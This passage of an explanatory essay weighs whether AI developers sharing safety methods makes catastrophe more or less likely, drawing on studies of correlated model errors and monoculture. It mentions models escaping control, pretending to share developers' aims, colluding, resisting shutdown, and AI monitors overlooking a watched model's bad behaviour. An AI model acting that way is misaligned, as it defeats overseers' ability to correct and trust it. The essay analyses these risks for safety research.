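The comparison reverses if disaster requires all four to fail. The chance is then 0.1⁴, or 0.01 percent, with independent methods, but still 10 percent with a shared one. The middle row of the table shows the case where there is a 5 percent chance of a flaw common to all four methods, and the rest of each developer's 10 percent comes from its own mistakes.

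| How the methods are related | At least one fails | All four fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 34% | 0.01% |
| Partly shared flaws | 23% | 5% |
| One shared method | 10% | 10% |

These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real probabilities. The average number of failures is 0.4 in every row, and sharing practices changes only whether the failures happen together.

One developer's failure is enough to cause irreversible harm when a single model can, for example, escape human control or give a terrorist a workable recipe for a pandemic virus. The terrorist needs to get past only the weakest developer's safeguards. In other cases, developers can make up for one another's failures, so all of them have to fail before the harm goes unchecked. If one company's model starts helping criminals break into computer networks, defenders can use the other companies' models to find and repair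 the weaknesses, provided those models are still sound.

Whether a shared method is safer also depends on how often it fails. If one failure is enough to cause harm, a shared method that fails 30 percent of the time is still safer than four independent methods that each fail 10 percent of the time. If harm occurs only when all four fail, the shared method is safer only if it fails less than once in 10,000 times.

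### Why some people call the likeness lucky

Some participants in online AI safety forums think it is fortunate that the leading developers build their models in much the same way. They argue that each different design might be dangerous enough to cause human extinction, so four developers using four designs take four such risks, while four developers sharing a design take only one. A developer with an unusual design might therefore add more danger than a more advanced developer using the common one.

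Their other reason is that safety researchers have only one design to study. Suppose researchers have a 50 percent chance of finding a serious flaw within a year if they all examine the same design. If they split their effort evenly among four designs, their chance of finding such a flaw in a given design falls to about 16 percent.

The argument works best for dangers that come from the design. Developers with identical designs can still have a model stolen, skip a test or rush a release, and one developer's mistakes of this kind are largely independent of another's. The argument also assumes that one failure is enough to cause disaster.

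*a quick list of some problems in ai alignment as a field*, a post on another forum, takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that worlds that survive advanced AI would have many more uncorrelated approaches to alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. It adds that this variety need not create extra risk while the approaches remain theoretical. Both views can be right if companies deploy one design while researchers explore several, but eventually someone has to try a new approach on a powerful model.

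### Whether separate developers fail separately

Developers that work separately may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one covering 349 models and the other 71. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 percent on the second. Random guessing among the wrong answers would have produced rates of 13 and 33 percent. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when different companies had built them on different architectures.

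Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even independent models would agree on wrong answers more often than random guessers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, allowed for this by using other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, agreement was still above chance. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (the maximum), it averaged 0.17 for the pairs whose writing had the most similar underlying patterns and 0.09 for the least similar pairs. Variety therefore helps reduce shared errors, but hiring a second company does not guarantee variety.

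Similarity between models matters most where developers use one model to check another. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each only with models from other developers in its band. More capable models made more similar mistakes. In a separate experiment, models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. A monitor from a rival company may therefore make the same mistakes as the model it watches and overlook its bad behaviour.

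Adding more models does not reliably solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, while the best single model managed 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the correct models were often outvoted. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. A vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

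Similarity also has benefits when the shared judgement is sound. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) put AI traders into a simulated market. As the traders' share of the market grew, prices followed the asset's true value more closely. In a market made up entirely of AI traders, giving them all the same false commentary raised the average pricing error to between five and seven times its baseline.

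These studies covered exam answers, programs and trades, not catastrophic safety failures, so they cannot supply real numbers for the table. They do make it unlikely that the independent row describes AI developers.

### Safety methods with the same weaknesses

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, considered seven methods of making AI systems safe and seven conditions that might make those methods fail, such as a sudden jump in ability or a model that pretends to share its developer's aims. They relied on reasoning and published results, and they call their conclusions exploratory.

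The cheap methods that fit existing training shared nearly all their weaknesses. Training on human feedback was vulnerable to five of the seven conditions. Training on another AI's feedback and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one were vulnerable to the same five and to collusion between AI systems. Methods with different weaknesses tended to cost more or to require a different way of building models.

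Dung and Mai are concerned with layers of protection within a single system. Ten methods that each fail one time in ten would all fail once in ten billion times if they were independent, but once in ten if their failures were perfectly correlated. The same calculation suggests that developers could get the benefits of sharing methods without much danger if those methods were different enough from one another. Suppose each of the four developers used all four methods from the first example, and any one method was enough to prevent disaster. Even if a method that failed at one developer failed at all of them, the chance of disaster would be 0.01 percent, provided the four methods failed independently. If the methods had the 5 percent common flaw, the chance would be about 5 percent.

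### When the best choice for each is worse for all

Developers who each act sensibly on their own may not arrive at a mixture of practices. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled two firms that hire from the same applicants, one after the other. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm. Under fairly general conditions, and without anything unusual happening, there is a level of accuracy at which both firms prefer the algorithm but together hire worse people than if both had used their own judgement. When both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the runner-up from a ranking that may contain a mistake, whereas its own ranking would have been an independent judgement.

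Raghavan later co-wrote a partial defence of uniformity, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). It points out that separate algorithms also make correlated errors, and that a shared one can combine the information in all of them. In its simulations with 1,000 applicants, a combined algorithm performed best, separate algorithms came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that uniformity seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models.

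Hedden and Raghavan also rely on competition to limit the damage, because a firm can hire good applicants its rivals have overlooked. This works less well for AI safety, because a developer that finds a danger its rivals have missed may have to delay its own product, and most of the benefit goes to other people. The combined algorithm is a more useful precedent, since it corresponds to a standard that includes the best test from every developer. SaferAI's scores showed how far each developer was from that standard.

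### How quick copying ends the search

Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously the objection that uniformity discourages people from trying anything new. March (1991) showed in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* how this can happen even when everybody is trying to learn. In his computer model, 50 people hold beliefs about 30 features of the world, each of which is either true or false. Their organization's official beliefs start out blank. In every period, people adopt some of the official beliefs, and the official beliefs move toward those of the people who know more than the organization does.

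March ran the model 80 times for each setting. Everybody eventually held the same beliefs, right or wrong, and learning stopped. When people adopted the official beliefs quickly, they ended up knowing less than when they adopted them slowly, because the organization could learn only from those who still disagreed with it. The best results came when people learned slowly from the organization and it learned quickly from them. Before learning stopped, quick learners benefited from the presence of slow ones, but not the other way around, so people had little reason to learn slowly.

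March then let the world change by giving each feature a 2 percent chance of reversing in every period. The official beliefs improved for a while and then decayed until they were no better than chance. Replacing a tenth of the people in each period prevented this. The newcomers knew less than the people they replaced, but they brought different beliefs. March noted that recruits chosen because they already thought like the organization would help much less.

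If the 50 people in March's model stand for developers and the official beliefs stand for a common safety template, the model gives a reason not to adopt the template too quickly. AI models' abilities change every few months, so beliefs about how to test them go out of date. New staff who come from a rival that uses the same template are the kind of recruits March thought would help least.

March's model is an imperfect comparison because it simulated people in one organization, and only about a dozen developers have frameworks. The AI case is also harder than the one he simulated, because his organization could learn from the people who were right, while nobody yet knows which developer is right about preventing a catastrophe.

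### Early models that stay in place

DiMaggio and Powell thought that powerful groups who intervene while a field is still forming can define what a proper organization looks like, and that others may not question that definition for years. March explained how an inferior method can survive even without a powerful group behind it. People get better at whatever they already do, so a superior alternative looks worse when they first try it.

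Suppose a developer's usual test catches 70 of every 100 dangerous behaviours after years of refinement. A new kind of test catches 50 at first but would catch 90 after a year of work. A developer with a release due next month will keep the old test, and so will its rivals. If they all make that choice before every release, none of them will develop the better test. The laws that now require a safety framework also make it harder for a developer to depart from the usual outline.

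Developers have so far kept most of the headings that the first three companies chose, but they have repeatedly rewritten the promises under them.

### When there may be no second chance

Industries have usually abandoned bad standard practices because of accidents. The Three Mile Island accident led US electricity companies to set up their own inspectors, and most of the country's reactors kept running. Mengesha argues that this kind of learning may be impossible for advanced AI, because the harm could be too severe and arrive too fast. When developers use different practices, one developer's failure normally shows the others what to avoid. If the first serious failure is too severe to recover from, that advantage disappears, and the 34 percent risk for varied practices in the table looks much worse than the 10 percent risk for shared ones.

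Developers would then have to get the benefits of varied practices before release. They could hide known faults in a test model, have several teams look for them with different methods, and compare the results. This would not reproduce a real catastrophe, but it would show whether two methods miss the same faults at a stage when missing them would do little harm.

Supporters of a common baseline can reply that shared practices are easier to upgrade. Hedden and Raghavan argue similarly that discrimination in hiring is easier to find and remove when one algorithm produces every decision. If researchers find that a shared test misses a dangerous ability, one correction could serve every developer, so four teams would not each have to discover the problem.

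The argument for shared practices depends on how quickly a correction reaches every developer. Developers have gone a year or more without copying many of their rivals' better commitments, so quick correction would probably require a body with the power to set deadlines. Uniformity also helps attackers, since a trick that defeats a shared safeguard works against every developer that has not yet fixed it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that even models developed separately may have vulnerabilities in common.

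Uniformity is less risky in emergency procedures. Mengesha notes that nuclear regulators use a standard classification of incidents, so that people in different organizations can understand a report without first agreeing on its terms. For AI, he proposes a public registry where developers, cloud companies and governments would file their plans for particular emergencies. The plans could differ, but a common format would let the registry's staff find gaps and conflicts before an emergency.

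Dung and Mai recommend keeping some safety methods in reserve. If models trained in the usual way began to resist being shut down, developers would need a different, already tested way to train them. Few companies will pay to develop a method they don't expect to use, particularly one that makes their models less capable, so Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects may be better placed to do it.
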